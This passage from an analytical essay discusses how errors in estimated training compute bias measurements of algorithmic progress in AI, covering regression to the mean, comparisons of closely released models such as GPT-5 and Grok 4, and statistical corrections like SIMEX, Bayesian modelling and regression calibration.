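A third approach is to find the AI models that reach a given capability with the least compute and measure how quickly that minimum falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used it to estimate that the compute required fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. This method is especially exposed to regression to the mean, since an AI model may be selected only because someone underestimated its compute.

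The bias grows with the number of candidates. Suppose one AI model reaches a certain capability in the first year and ten reach it in the second, all with the same true compute. If 90% of estimates are within a factor of 3 of the true value, the lowest of the ten will typically be 2.8 times too low. A graph of the lowest estimate each year would then show the required compute falling almost threefold, even though it hadn't changed.

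Errors in compute estimates distort annual rates of progress more when the models compared were released close together. *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated to a year, this implies progress by a factor of $5^{12}$, or 244 million, which the article treats as dubious. If each compute estimate had a 90% range spanning a factor of 10, and the errors were independent, the range for their ratio would span a factor of 26, so the two models might have used the same amount of compute.

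Researchers can avoid relying on estimated compute by training AI models themselves. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* trained models with older and newer designs and found that the newer designs' advantage grows with scale. But the experiments used at most $10^{18}$ operations, so the comparison with leading AI models requires extrapolating to $10^{23}$, which introduces its own uncertainty.

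### What a correction would need

None of the main analyses by Ho, Mertens or Whitfill and their colleagues simulates the effect of compute error or treats true compute as a latent variable. Epoch AI's grades make both approaches possible. An evaluator could correct both effects with SIMEX, setting the noise added to each AI model's compute estimate according to its grade, or with a Bayesian model that includes error in compute, with wider scatter for lower grades and an error shared by models from the same developer.

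Regression calibration also works, but the evaluator has to shrink each estimate towards the trend for its release date. Shrinking towards the overall average only rescales the compute axis. In the invented example with a factor of 3, shrinking towards the overall average with the broad sample's $\kappa$ of 0.96 would raise the effect of compute from 0.81 to 0.84 and leave the effect of a year at 0.41. Shrinking towards the release-date trend restores the true values of 1 and 0.3.

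All three corrections would overcorrect if the errors were mostly Berkson errors. Some open AI models have enough published detail for both of Epoch AI's methods, which could help settle this. An evaluator could set aside the published parameter and token counts, estimate compute from the hardware as an outsider would, and compare the result with $6ND$. Regressing the logarithm of the $6ND$ figure on the logarithm of the outsider's estimate and the release date would show how far to shrink such estimates, much as comparing baselines with earlier estimates does for task times. The same shrinkage would suit closed AI models only if outsiders have equally good information about them, and they usually have less about the largest ones.
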